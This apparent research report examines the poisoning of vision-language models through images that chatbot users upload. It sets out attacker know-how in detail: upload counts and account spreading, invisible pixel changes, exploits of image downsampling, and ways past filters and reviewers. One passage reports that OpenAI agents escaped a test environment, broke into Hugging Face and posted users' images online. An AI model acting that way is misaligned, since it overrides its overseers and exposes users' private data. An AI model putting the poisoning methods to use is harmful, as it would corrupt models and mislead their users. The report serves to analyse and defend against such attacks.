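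| *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* | 1,000 among 400 million images | Picks images whose existing captions suit the attack |
| Wan and colleagues (text) | 100, with about 5,000 examples | Supplies the labels |
| Souly and colleagues (text) | 250 documents | Writes the whole text |

Whether the attacker controls the answer matters most. If a user uploads Shadowcast's altered picture of a low-fuel light and asks what it means, a chatbot with the same image encoder as the model in training will probably answer "engine light". That would make the training example harmless, as happens when such a model relabels the altered café receipt.

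The attacker therefore needs a picture that today's chatbot reads correctly but the next model's encoder misreads. This is possible if the developer changes encoders between versions, but the attacker would have to prepare the picture for an encoder he has probably never seen.

He could instead name the light in his question, for example by asking "How far can I drive with this low-fuel light on?" The chatbot would then probably talk about fuel. But the training example would also contain the hint, so the model might learn only to believe what users tell it. None of the experiments tested either approach.

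ImgTrojan is difficult for a chatbot user to carry out because the model would have to describe an ordinary photo by writing out a jailbreak prompt, which it would not normally do unless the user dictated the text. The attack by Jian and Yang is a little closer to what a user could do, because the target model wrote all the answers they used. However, they attached a reply about a picture of a red light to a picture of a green one, as the rejected answer, and a chatbot user can't move replies between pictures.

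None of these researchers poisoned a model through a live chat product. Souly and colleagues came closest to a commercial system when they poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own copy of a model on data they supply. The poisoned examples reached that copy without any sampling or relabelling, and other customers never used it. The researchers write that they have not demonstrated a successful end-to-end attack.

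The researchers did not attack live products, but this is only weak evidence that such an attack would fail. A successful attack would mislead real users, which is a good reason for researchers not to try one. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* replaced images only in a local copy of the data for this reason. An outsider who tried would also find it hard to tell whether a later model's mistakes came from their images.

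### How many uploads would that take?

If the developer picks uploads at random and then filters them, the number an attacker must send is, on average,

uploads needed = poisons needed / (sampling rate × filter pass rate)

If an attack needs 100 poisoned images in the training set, the company samples 1% of uploads, and its filters let 80% of the poisoned images pass, the attacker must upload 100 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 12,500 poisoned images. At a sampling rate of 0.1%, the attacker must upload 125,000. The rates here and in the table are assumptions, because the companies do not publish theirs.

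| Poisons needed | 10% sampled | 1% sampled | 0.1% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 625 | 6,250 | 62,500 |
| 100 | 1,250 | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| 250 | 3,125 | 31,250 | 312,500 |

An attacker who uploaded 12,500 poisoned images would get fewer than 100 into the training set about half the time. To be 95% sure of getting at least 100 in, the attacker would have to upload roughly 14,700. Getting at least one image in takes proportionally more extra uploads, since 125 give only a 63% chance and a 95% chance requires about 370.

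The pass rate of 80% has some support. Tao and colleagues tested their poisons against a common filter that discards images whose captions do not match them, and 78% passed. But for this test they added the original caption after the jailbreak prompt. In a separate test, poisons written this way produced harmful answers only 17.1% of the time with the first jailbreak prompt and 3.7% with the second, both below the 21.6% for ordinary LLaVA. An attacker may therefore have to weaken a poison to get it past a filter, and the formula does not account for this.

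Preparing the pictures would take a modest amount of computing. Xu and colleagues needed 86 seconds on one graphics card to prepare a picture, so 12,500 pictures would take about 12 days and 125,000 about four months, or less with more cards. Sending the pictures without attracting attention is probably harder. At the earlier pace of 1,000 pictures a day from ten accounts, sending 12,500 would take 12.5 days and sending 125,000 would take 125 days.

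The uncertainty about number and share matters more than any of these rates. For a developer with a million fine-tuning examples, Shadowcast's result implies very different amounts of work:

| | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons needed | 50 | About 14,300 |
| Uploads needed (1% sampled, 80% pass) | 6,250 | About 1.8 million |

One patient person could upload 6,250 images, but uploading 1.8 million would take an organised operation with many accounts, which the company would have a good chance of noticing.

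The distinction also matters when a developer trains on more uploads. Raising the sampling rate from 1% to 10% brings in ten times as many poisoned images and ten times as many clean ones. An attacker with ten poisoned images in the training set would then have 100 without uploading any more. This helps the attacker if the attack depends on the number of poisoned images, but not if it depends on their share of the training set.

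### Compression, cropping and further training

Processing pictures before training can disrupt the tiny pixel changes that Shadowcast relies on, but it doesn't reliably stop the attack. Xu and colleagues found that the attack remained effective for three of their four goals after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, and for all four after random resizing and cropping. The attack generally worked better when the attacker allowed for the processing while preparing the pictures. A chat service that already compresses uploads to save space therefore gets a little protection, but it shouldn't rely on it.

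Further training on clean data has produced mixed results. Tao and colleagues took the models they had poisoned with 92 images and trained them on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's data. For the first jailbreak prompt, harmful answers fell from 83.5% to 20.3%. For the second, they rose from 28.1% to 39.6%. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the model more conversational and so less likely to refuse. They conclude that the backdoor is hard to remove. That seems too pessimistic about the first prompt, because 20.3% is about what unpoisoned LLaVA scores.

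Souly and colleagues saw a text backdoor fade slowly as they continued training on clean text. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive all the later training a commercial model goes through.

Training less is another possible defense. Wan and colleagues found that their text models learned the poison later than they learned the real tasks. When they stopped after two passes over the data instead of ten, the attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 21.4%, and the model lost 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy. They also found that removing the 6.3% of examples the model predicted least well eliminated half of the poisons and reduced the attack's success rate to 35.2%, with a loss of 3 points of accuracy. Stopping early would probably do little against Shadowcast, which succeeded after a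 single pass.

### Relabelling

Relabelling is the more promising defence against chatbot users because it removes what influence they have over the answer. It would defeat ImgTrojan completely, since the pictures in that attack are ordinary and a new caption would leave nothing harmful in the example.

Relabelling's effect on Shadowcast would depend on the attacker's goal. For the low-fuel light, the poison would still work after a person relabelled the images, as with the café receipt. If the goal is to make junk food seem healthy, relabelling should work better. The poisoned pictures show nutritious meals, and the attacker's text has to stress how healthy they are. Xu and colleagues warn that a plain caption, such as a list of the vegetables on the table, can make the poison much weaker. A developer's relabelling would often produce that kind of caption.

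The lower success rates that Wan and colleagues got with correctly labelled poisons also suggest that relabelling can weaken an attack without stopping it.

If a model does the relabelling, an attacker could target that model. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) study this problem for image generators in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. Developers of image generators often use a vision-language model to write the training captions. An altered picture can make that model write a false caption, and the developer then trains the generator on it. Duan and colleagues also list attacking the captioning model as an indirect way to attack the models trained on its output.

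The same could happen with uploads. Suppose an attacker who cannot write the labels himself alters a photo of a red traffic light so that the developer's relabelling model labels it "green". If the model in training has a different encoder and still represents the light as red, it learns to associate red lights with the label "green". To prevent this, a developer could have two models with different encoders label each picture and discard any that they label differently. The attacker would then have to fool both models in the same way, which should be harder. Running two models would cost more, and the check would also discard some unaltered pictures that are merely difficult to read.

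### Caps on accounts

If a developer takes at most five training examples from each account, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned images needs at least 20 accounts. In practice he needs a few more, because some accounts will by chance have fewer than five images selected, and the cap discards any beyond five from the others. With 625 uploads from each account, 1% sampling and an 80% pass rate, an account contributes about 4.1 poisoned images on average, so he would need about 25 accounts.

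| Cap per account | Accounts for 50 poisons | Accounts for 100 | Accounts for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are minimums. The last row uses the cap that OpenAI applied to text prompts for InstructGPT, which would do almost nothing against attacks of this size. A cap has to be well below the number of poisoned images an attacker needs, which for fine-tuning means a cap in the single digits.

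A low cap would barely affect a large developer, which has far more eligible conversations than it needs and can take a few from each of many users. How much the cap hinders an attacker depends on how hard it is to open an account. If an email address is enough, the attacker can open 25 accounts in an afternoon. If each account needs its own phone number or a paid subscription, the attack becomes noticeably more expensive. It would also be fairly easy to spot 25 new accounts that each upload 625 pictures of dashboards. Spreading the same 15,600 or so uploads over 1,000 accounts would leave each with only about 16 pictures, but the attacker would then have to open and maintain 1,000 accounts.

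## Why can people not check every image?

People send chatbots far more images than any workforce could look at. A developer could check the ones it selects for fine-tuning, since there may be only a few hundred thousand, but its reviewers would still miss some attacks. They cannot see the tiny pixel changes used in clean-label poisoning, and they would have no reason to suspect a single receipt with a green star in the corner.

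Checking also intrudes on the privacy of the honest users who send nearly all of the images. Contractors who reviewed data for Meta have described seeing users' selfies, explicit photos and financial documents.

### How many images do people upload?

There appear to be no public figures for how many images people upload to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or for the share of conversations that contain one. The closest figures for ChatGPT come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. By the end of July 2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and in June people on its consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day. Just over 7% of messages were about "multimedia", up from 2% a year earlier. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the share at 7.8% and the number of ChatGPT users at more than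 1 billion.

The multimedia category is a poor measure of uploads. It combines requests to analyse an image, to create one, and to generate or find other media. The sorting software also put each message in only one category, so a photographed algebra problem may have counted as tutoring. The true share of messages with an uploaded image could therefore be well below 7% or above it.

Multimedia messages, at 7% of 2.6 billion, come to about 180 million a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT's most popular features* (2025), which draws on OpenAI's statistics, reports that uploading an image is more popular than creating one. If half of the multimedia messages included an upload, people would be sending ChatGPT about 90 million images a day. This is a guess, and the real number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

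Counts of generated images are easier to find than counts of uploaded ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and the company's image models for software developers. Some of these start from an uploaded photo, but the figure counts only the images the models produce, so we can learn little from it about what users send.

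Google has published counts of submitted pictures, but for a search product, Google Lens, which lets people search with a picture instead of words. *How well do you know Google Search?*, on Google's marketing site Think with Google, reports over 20 billion Lens searches a month. A later page on the same site reports more than 100 billion in part of one year, apparently 2025. For AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google's search engine, *AI Mode U.S. Insights* reports only that more than one search in six uses something other than text, which includes voice.

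### Ten seconds per image

If a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each image and works 1,800 hours a year, the labour adds up as follows.

| Images | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 278 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 2,780 | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 27,800 | 15 |
| 90 million | 250,000 | 139 |
| 1 billion | 2.78 million | 1,540 |

At 90 million uploads a day, OpenAI would need about 50,700 full-time reviewers to keep up. That figure assumes ten seconds per image, which is optimistic. A reviewer can notice nudity or a dog labeled "cat" in that time, but might need a minute to add up a restaurant bill and compare the total with the chatbot's reply. At a minute per image, every figure in the table would be six times as large.

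A developer needs to check only the uploads it will train on. If it selects 100,000 images for fine-tuning, one person could look at all of them in seven weeks. Checking a million images at a minute each would take one person about nine working years and cost roughly 330,000 dollars at an assumed wage of 20 dollars an hour. A company that trains frontier models can afford that. When paid workers relabel the images, they have to look at every one anyway.

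The amount of labour explains why nobody checks every upload, but it doesn't explain well why a fine-tuning set would go unchecked. It would be a good explanation if the developer used hundreds of millions of user images in an early stage of training. For fine-tuning, how much a reviewer can notice matters more.

### What would a random check catch?

Suppose 100 of 10 million images are poisoned and people review 1% of the images, chosen at random. Each poisoned image has a 99% chance of going unreviewed, so reviewers have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one.

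A reviewer may look at a poison without recognising it. If k is the number of poisoned images, s the share that people review and d the chance that a reviewer recognises a poison on seeing it, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ

If reviewers recognise one poison in ten, the chance of catching at least one falls from 63% to about 9.5%. The value of d here is assumed, as are the numbers in the last row of the next table. In that row, software flags 10,000 suspicious uploads, for example because they come from new accounts that send many similar pictures, and these uploads include half of the poisons.

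| What people review | Hours | Poisons they see | Poisons they recognise | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at random | 278 | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10% at random | 2,780 | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| Everything | 27,800 | 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 suspicious uploads | 28 | 50 | 5 | 99.5% |

Even if people review everything, they miss about 90 of the 100 poisons, so human review at this recognition rate can't clean a dataset. At best, the developer learns that somebody is attacking and then has to find the other poisons another way, such as by checking everything else the same account sent.

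The formula also overstates how well human review works, because it treats each look at a poisoned image as an independent chance to notice the poison. An attacker will probably make all the poisoned images in the same way, so a reviewer who can't recognise one is unlikely to recognise the next. Suppose reviewers can recognise every poisoned image from one attack in ten and none from the other nine. Reviewing all 10 million images would then catch only 10% of attacks, while the formula gives over 99.9%.

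Some poisoned examples also look suspicious only when seen together. One receipt with a green star and the answer "This expense is approved" could be a harmless oddity, while ten in a row would make most people curious. With a 1% random sample, the chance that reviewers see at least two of the 100 poisoned examples is about 26%. If 50 people share the work, those two will probably go to different reviewers.

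Random review works better against an attacker who has to send many pictures. In the earlier example, the attacker had to upload 12,500 poisoned images to get 100 into training. Reviewers checking 1% of all uploads would see about 125 of these and, if they recognized one in ten, would notice about 12. But at 90 million uploads a day, reviewing 1% would take about 500 full-time workers.

### Looking where the poisons are likely to be

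Review of suspicious uploads does much better in the table because poisons make up 0.5% of those uploads, compared with 0.001% of the whole pool. A reviewer therefore finds 500 times as many per hour. The reviewer can also look at an account's pictures side by side, which is the best way to notice the star.

Reviewing only the images that software flags depends on how well the software chooses them. If an attacker spreads poisoned images over 1,000 accounts, no account sends an unusual number, and the software may flag hardly any of them. Grouping uploads by what they show would still put the attacker's images together, but the groups would also include honest users' images. The several hundred VisionArena conversations about an obscure financial platform are the kind of group that software would flag, and a reviewer who read all of them might still not know whether the sender was testing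 web pages or planning an attack.

Honest users with unusual habits would also attract attention. Someone who photographs the same rash every morning for two months to ask whether it is healing looks a lot like an attacker trying to poison a model's training data on skin conditions.

### What can a reviewer not see?

d may be close to zero when the pixel changes are invisible, and then reviewing more images doesn't help. A reviewer shown one of Jian and Yang's poisoned examples would see an ordinary green traffic light with the correct answer "green" and approve it.

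A reviewer who notices an odd phrase in text can search the whole dataset for it and find every copy within minutes. A pattern of pixel changes that nobody can see is harder to search for, especially if the attacker computes a different pattern for each picture.

The reviewer may also see a different version of a picture from the one the model receives. Developers usually resize images before passing them to the encoder. LLaVA-1.5, the model in the fuel-light experiment, takes images at 336 by 336 pixels, while a 12-megapixel phone photo has about a hundred times as many pixels. If the software shrinks the photo by keeping one pixel from each block, about 1% of the pixels determine the model's entire input. An attacker could alter only those pixels, so that a reviewer looking at the full-size photo would see the original with faint speckles while the model received a different picture. Better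 resizing methods take the average of neighbouring pixels, which makes this attack harder.

Some newer models read large images in several detailed pieces, so a reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each thumbnail could also miss a small star that the model receives clearly.

A developer can fix part of this by showing reviewers the exact copy that the model receives. It could also show them the model's description next to the picture. If a reviewer sees a receipt from café A and the model describes one from café B, the cause might be an attack that imitates another picture's encoder vectors, but it might equally be an ordinary mistake, since models make many. The comparison would probably help less against Jian and Yang's method, which doesn't need the model to misread the poisoned picture itself.

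### What do developers use human reviewers for?

Companies that describe human review mostly present it as a way to improve answers and to catch abuse by users.

Google gives the most detail. It writes in its Gemini privacy notice that people, including workers at outside firms, review a "subset" of chats and judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful. Reviewers may see uploaded photos if the user has left activity saving on. They may also see screenshots that Gemini takes while operating apps on someone's Android phone. Google does not give the size of the subset or the resolution at which reviewers see pictures.

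If a user turns off activity saving, people stop reviewing their chats to improve products, but may still look at them to "protect Google, our users, and the public". That wording is broad enough to include a search for poisoned data, though Google doesn't mention one.

Google removes the account link before it sends chats to outside firms, so a contractor who notices a strange receipt cannot look at what else that account uploaded. Random review depends on this kind of follow-up, and removing the link makes it much harder. Google may handle suspected attackers differently. For AI Mode searches that draw on a person's email or photo library, Google disconnects the data before review "unless it's to address abuse or harm".

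For those searches, Google also limits what reviewers see. They normally get summaries based on the person's photo library instead of the photos themselves, except in cases of abuse or when the user sends feedback. Reviewers may still see pictures that someone uploads directly to AI Mode, depending on the settings. A summary protects the owner of the photos fairly well, but it would be useless for finding a poisoned image, because the reviewer would read "a receipt from café B" and have no picture to compare it with.

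Chatterji and colleagues write that nobody on OpenAI's usage research team ever saw the content of users' messages. One model removed personal details and another sorted the messages into categories. The researchers tested the sorting on conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. OpenAI's regular usage statistics use a sample of 100,000 messages a month, according to its *Data Dictionary*. At June 2025 volume, that is about one message in 800,000.

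Chatterji and colleagues report that, in similar research, Anthropic's researchers manually checked 100 conversations that its systems had flagged and another 100 chosen at random. Both companies were studying how people use chatbots, so neither example shows whether their staff look at images before training.

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of the Stanford study of six developers' privacy policies, reports that some of the companies allow people to review chat transcripts for model training.

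### Contractors who saw private pictures

The best accounts of what reviewers see concern Meta. In 2025, Business Insider interviewed four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that, according to these workers, users sent selfies and "explicit photos" and talked to the chatbot as if it were a friend or a romantic partner. The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other technology companies. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that two of the four had seen selfies.

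Meta told Smith that it limits the personal information contractors see and has rules for how they handle it. It added that on projects to personalise its AI, contractors may see certain personal information under its published policies. Meta's account and the workers' could both be accurate if the limits work on some projects and are looser on others.

A more serious case began in February 2026, when the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into Meta's smart glasses. Workers in Kenya were labelling footage from the glasses for Sama, a company Meta had hired. Fortune (2026) reports that the workers had seen people undressing or using the toilet, and sensitive financial documents. One worker thought that the people in the videos didn't know about the recording, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording".

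According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, some faces remained visible even though Meta's process was supposed to filter them. Lawsuits and regulatory inquiries followed. Meta paused the work and then ended its contract with Sama, which affected 1,108 workers. The contract ended less than two months after the Swedish report, according to a BBC article cited in Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

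Glasses with a camera can record things by accident, while a person who uploads a photo to a chatbot knows which photo they are sending. But much of the review process is the same. In both cases, the user agrees to some form of data sharing, software tries to remove identifying details, and a contractor the user has never heard of sees whatever remains.

These accounts come from a few workers at one company, so they can't show how often reviewers see such material. But they make it hard to believe that de-identification reliably keeps private pictures from reviewers.

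### More checking means more exposure

In the example with 100 poisons among 10 million images, reviewers who check images at random and recognise one in ten of the poisons they see will look at about a million pictures for every poison they recognise. Almost all of those pictures belong to honest people, and if the contractors' accounts are typical, a few will be pictures that the sender would be horrified to show anyone. If reviewers check only the 10,000 suspicious uploads, they see about 2,000 pictures per recognised poison. Targeted review is therefore both more effective and less intrusive for users as a whole, although it may be worse for someone whose photo of a rash is flagged as suspicious.

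Users' images and chats remain exposed after a reviewer has seen them. Google keeps reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them from the account. If Google reviewed ten times as many chats under the same rules, there would be ten times as many that users couldn't delete during that period.

A developer could ask users for separate permission before showing their pictures to human reviewers. That would be fairer than mentioning the practice only in a privacy notice, but it would be a poor security measure if the developer still trained on pictures from users who refused, because an attacker would refuse. To prevent this, the developer would have to train only on pictures its reviewers may see, which would leave it with less data.

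Better software for removing explicit pictures before review would help protect both the workers and the users. It shouldn't make poisoned images much harder to find, because an attacker has good reason to send ordinary images, such as dashboards or receipts. Blurring faces is less straightforward, because if the model trains on the original picture while the reviewer sees a blurred copy, an attacker can hide the trigger on a face.

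A developer could test fairly easily whether showing users' photos to reviewers improves security. It could prepare a few hundred poisoned pictures, mix them in with the ones its reviewers see, keep them out of training and count how many the reviewers report. This would replace the invented recognition rate of one in ten with a measured rate for each type of attack. If reviewers reported almost none of the pictures with invisible changes, showing them more users' photos to find such poisons would be very hard to justify.

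## What do developers filter out, and can a bad image be traced later?

Developers clean training data mostly with software. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe filters for illegal or harmful content, and some of their documents also describe filters for personal details, duplicates and poor quality. A clean-label poison would get through nearly all of these filters, and none of the companies describes a check for poisoned user images.

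A poisoned image that gets past the filters is also hard to trace to its sender if the developer has removed the link between images and accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted users' images online and said it could not link the images to the people who had supplied them.

### The filters that developers describe

In its EU summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI writes that its screening for illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers. It also mentions quality and safety filtering in its general description of the training images, and deduplication for public datasets. In the part on user data, it mentions only filtering that reduces personal information. The other filters probably cover pictures from chats too, but OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

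Google DeepMind writes that it removes irrelevant or harmful content, including pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material, from Gemini 3 Pro's data "on a case-by-case basis". For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes its removal of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" and gives no further detail. Anthropic also says in its notice on model training that deduplication can make a model less likely to reproduce its training material.

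The table explains how such filters generally work. The companies' own versions may differ.

| Filter | What it looks for | How it works | Effect on a clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data reduction | Names, contact details, account numbers | Software marks text that looks like a personal detail. It then deletes or replaces it. | None, if the attacker includes no personal details |
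| Metadata removal | The time, place and device recorded in the image file | The file stores these separately from the pixels. Software deletes them and keeps the picture. | Leaves the altered pixels, and may delete a clue to the sender |
| Hash matching | Copies of known illegal images | Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each picture. It compares this with a list of fingerprints of catalogued files. | None, because the poison is not on the list |
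| Safety classifiers | Sexual, violent or otherwise forbidden content | A model trained on labelled examples gives each picture or text a score. The developer discards whatever scores above a threshold. | None, because a receipt or dashboard gets a low score |
| Deduplication | Copies and near copies | Software compares the fingerprints or vectors of the examples. It keeps one example from each matching group. | Removes repeats of one picture but keeps poisons made from different photos |
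| Quality scoring | Blurred pictures, irrelevant content, bad answers | Fixed rules or a model score each example. The developer keeps the high scorers. | Usually none, because the picture is clear and the answer is right |

Deduplication is the most useful of these against poisoning. Jian and Yang's larger attacks used about 614 poisoned pairs made from fewer than 280 pictures. Keeping only one pair from each group of near-identical pictures would probably have removed more than half of the poison. An attacker could get around this by photographing more traffic lights.

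Quality scoring may even help an attacker. If it discards half of the honest uploads as blurred or pointless and keeps every poisoned one, the poisoned share of the data roughly doubles, as it does when half of the honest users opt out.

### Why other automated checks miss altered pixels

A text filter checks only the words, which are harmless and true in a clean-label poison. An image-text similarity score measures how well a caption fits a picture. An altered picture of a low-fuel light with the caption "low-fuel light" will score well unless the alterations cause the scoring model to misclassify it. A model-based auditor, prompted by the developer to judge whether an example looks right, will also pass this pair if it recognizes the low-fuel light as a person would.

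This suggests that a developer should run these checks with the same image encoder as the model it is training. In the fuel-light attack, that encoder produces the vectors of an engine light, so the correct caption would look wrong and the score should drop. The developer might then discard the picture as a labelling mistake without learning of the attack. But the checks would probably still miss Jian and Yang's poisons, which the model can read correctly.

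OpenAI says it uses "AI judges" to check past conversations, where the user's settings allow it, for signs that the user became upset, and to assess whether ChatGPT was the cause. A similar system could look for accounts that send dozens of nearly identical dashboards. It would have to compare conversations, because each one alone would show only a polite question, a correct answer and a satisfied user.

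The companies may check for poisoned images even though none has published such a check. On the European form, companies describe how they remove illegal content, but an altered photo of a dashboard isn't ordinarily illegal. They could mention a check for poisoned images in the optional box for other information about data processing, but OpenAI and Anthropic both entered "not applicable" there. A company might prefer to keep a detector secret, since an attacker who knows how it works can test poisoned images against it. Google DeepMind says that its quality filtering is partly meant "to mitigate risks", a phrase vague enough to include such a check.

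### Hash matching finds known illegal images

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload child sexual abuse material and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail. OpenAI compares uploads with fingerprints of known material from its own child safety team and from a library kept by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. It also uses a classifier from Thorn to look for uncatalogued material. When OpenAI finds such material, it bans the account and reports the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that passes these reports to the police.

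OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and an earlier OpenAI report give figures for two half-years. Anthropic has published counts for other periods, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society discusses a much larger number from Amazon.

| Company | Period | Reported to NCMEC | Where the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 74,559 pieces of content | On its platforms |
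| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,226 pieces of content | On its platforms |
| Anthropic | April 2024–March 2025 | 859 images | User uploads that matched known files |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content | On its services |
| Amazon | January–June 2025 | About 380,000 reports | Training data that matched known files |

OpenAI's count rose by 69% in a year. This doesn't necessarily mean that the number of offenders rose as fast, because ChatGPT also grew and detection may have improved. OpenAI says it can report the same file more than once if it appears in different accounts, so its totals don't give the number of different illegal images.

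Anthropic's figure of 859 images is small, but it is the clearest evidence that matching works on uploads. Anthropic says it found these images by comparing uploads to its own services with known material. At the time, it was still setting up tools to find new material.

The Amazon figure shows that matching can work on the scale of a training set. According to Stanford CIS, all of the roughly 380,000 reports came from automatically comparing Amazon's training data with a database of known files. However, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Amazon deliberately sets a broad threshold, which produces "a high percentage of false positives". The number of real matches must therefore be lower than 380,000, perhaps much lower.

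A broad threshold makes sense for training data because the software can then catch a known picture even after somebody has cropped or compressed it, and a mistaken match removes only one picture out of a great many. A developer could filter suspected poisoned pictures just as strictly if it had a test that separated them even slightly from ordinary ones.

### Why this does not work for new poisons

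Hash matching depends on a catalogue of fingerprints from known images. Offenders share the same child sexual abuse images for years, and investigators and child-protection groups record their fingerprints. An attacker who poisons a model can make new images for each attack and has no reason to circulate them, so a catalogue would contain nothing to match them against.

A classifier can detect uncatalogued abuse images because they share visible features, which poisoned images lack. One attack may use dashboards, another receipts, and another photos of healthy meals, and each image looks much like the thousands of harmless ones in the dataset.

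Matching would become useful once a developer had found one poisoned picture and could search the training set for copies of it. This search would find nearly all the poisoned examples if the attacker had used the same photo 100 times, but only the one already known if the attacker had used 100 different photos.

Developers can check how well their filters catch poisoned images by preparing 1,000 poisoned dashboards, running them through the filters and counting how many pass. Safeguards against child sexual abuse material are harder to check because, as OpenAI points out, American law forbids it to test its models with such material, even simulated.

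### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* quotes the company's post, in which OpenAI referred to "53 instances to date" and wrote, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." The links were not publicly listed, which would have made the images hard to find, but anyone who has an unlisted link can normally open it.

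OpenAI found the images while reviewing its agents' past actions. It began that review after disclosing in July that agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls the leak the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

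OpenAI's own agents took users' pictures out of the training data, so this was a leak rather than a poisoning attack. There are no reports of anyone adding harmful pictures to the data.

The pictures came from consumer accounts whose settings allowed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* states that the users had "authorised" this use, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is more accurate because the setting is on by default.

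OpenAI refused to say whether the pictures showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, which carries a Reuters report. The number of images is also unclear. Reuters reported 53, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) points out that the 53 cases could be 53 users, some of whom had uploaded several pictures.

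The number may also grow, since OpenAI gave it as a count "to date" and expected its review to take months. When OpenAI disclosed the leaks, the hosting sites had removed most of the pictures, and the company was still trying to get the rest taken down. It said the leaks happened before it tightened the security of its research environment in August.

### What the leak adds to the evidence on training

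OpenAI's EU summaries consist of general statements and ticked boxes. The leak is more concrete evidence, because the agents could post users' pictures only if those pictures were in their working environment. OpenAI said the agents had sent "training and evaluation data" to outside services. It did not name any model trained on the 53 images, so the leak does not establish that any released model was trained on them.

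It may also be a clue to how OpenAI uses the pictures. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model only predicts a stored answer and cannot open a website. An agent that uploads a picture to a hosting site is more likely to be working on a task about that picture. It might need a link, for example, because an online search tool accepts only links. This would fit reinforcement learning or testing, which do not need the logged reply. This is a guess, because the agents could also have been doing something else, such as preparing data.

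If the guess is right, an attacker who got a false reply into the log would gain nothing from it in this use of the data, but the altered picture would still reach the model.

### OpenAI could not tell whose images they were

According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, OpenAI first removes account details, then runs a version of a tool called Privacy Filter, which strips out names, contact details and account numbers. Reuters reports that the process also removes metadata. It is unclear how well the process works on words inside a picture, and three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some personal details might remain.

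OpenAI said it could not notify the affected users because its "technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with them. Good de-identification should have this effect, so that a researcher at OpenAI who comes across a photo of a rash cannot look up whose it is. But it also meant that the affected users could not learn from OpenAI that it had put their pictures on the internet.

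Removing the link between pictures and accounts also protects attackers. In the earlier example with a cap of five pictures per account, an attacker sent 625 poisoned dashboard pictures from each of 25 accounts and got about four from each into training. If an engineer later found one of them, the account link would let her immediately find the other three or so from that account, along with more than 600 that sampling had left out. The account's sign-up time, phone number or network address might then lead her to the other 24 accounts. Without the link, she would have to look for the other poisoned pictures among many dashboard pictures in the training set, most of them from drivers who wanted to know what a light meant.

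Companies can still identify the account behind an image when they check live chats. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, which required knowing which accounts had broken its rules. Tracing becomes difficult when a picture has already gone into a de-identified training set and someone becomes suspicious of it months later.

An engineer could try to get around this by computing the fingerprint of the suspicious dashboard image and searching the live chat logs for the same file. That would identify the sender only if the chat still existed, and an attacker can delete his chats. It would also undo the de-identification, so a company that has promised users not to do this should not be able to do it casually.

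### Ways to keep some traceability

The easiest improvement is to check accounts before removing account details. A developer can cap the number of pictures from each account, compare an account's pictures side by side and set aside accounts that all opened on the same afternoon. These steps use only information that the company already holds and need not delay de-identification by more than a few days. They don't help with an attack that the developer discovers later.

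For later discoveries, a developer could replace each account's name with a temporary code:

code = H(secret key, account, month)

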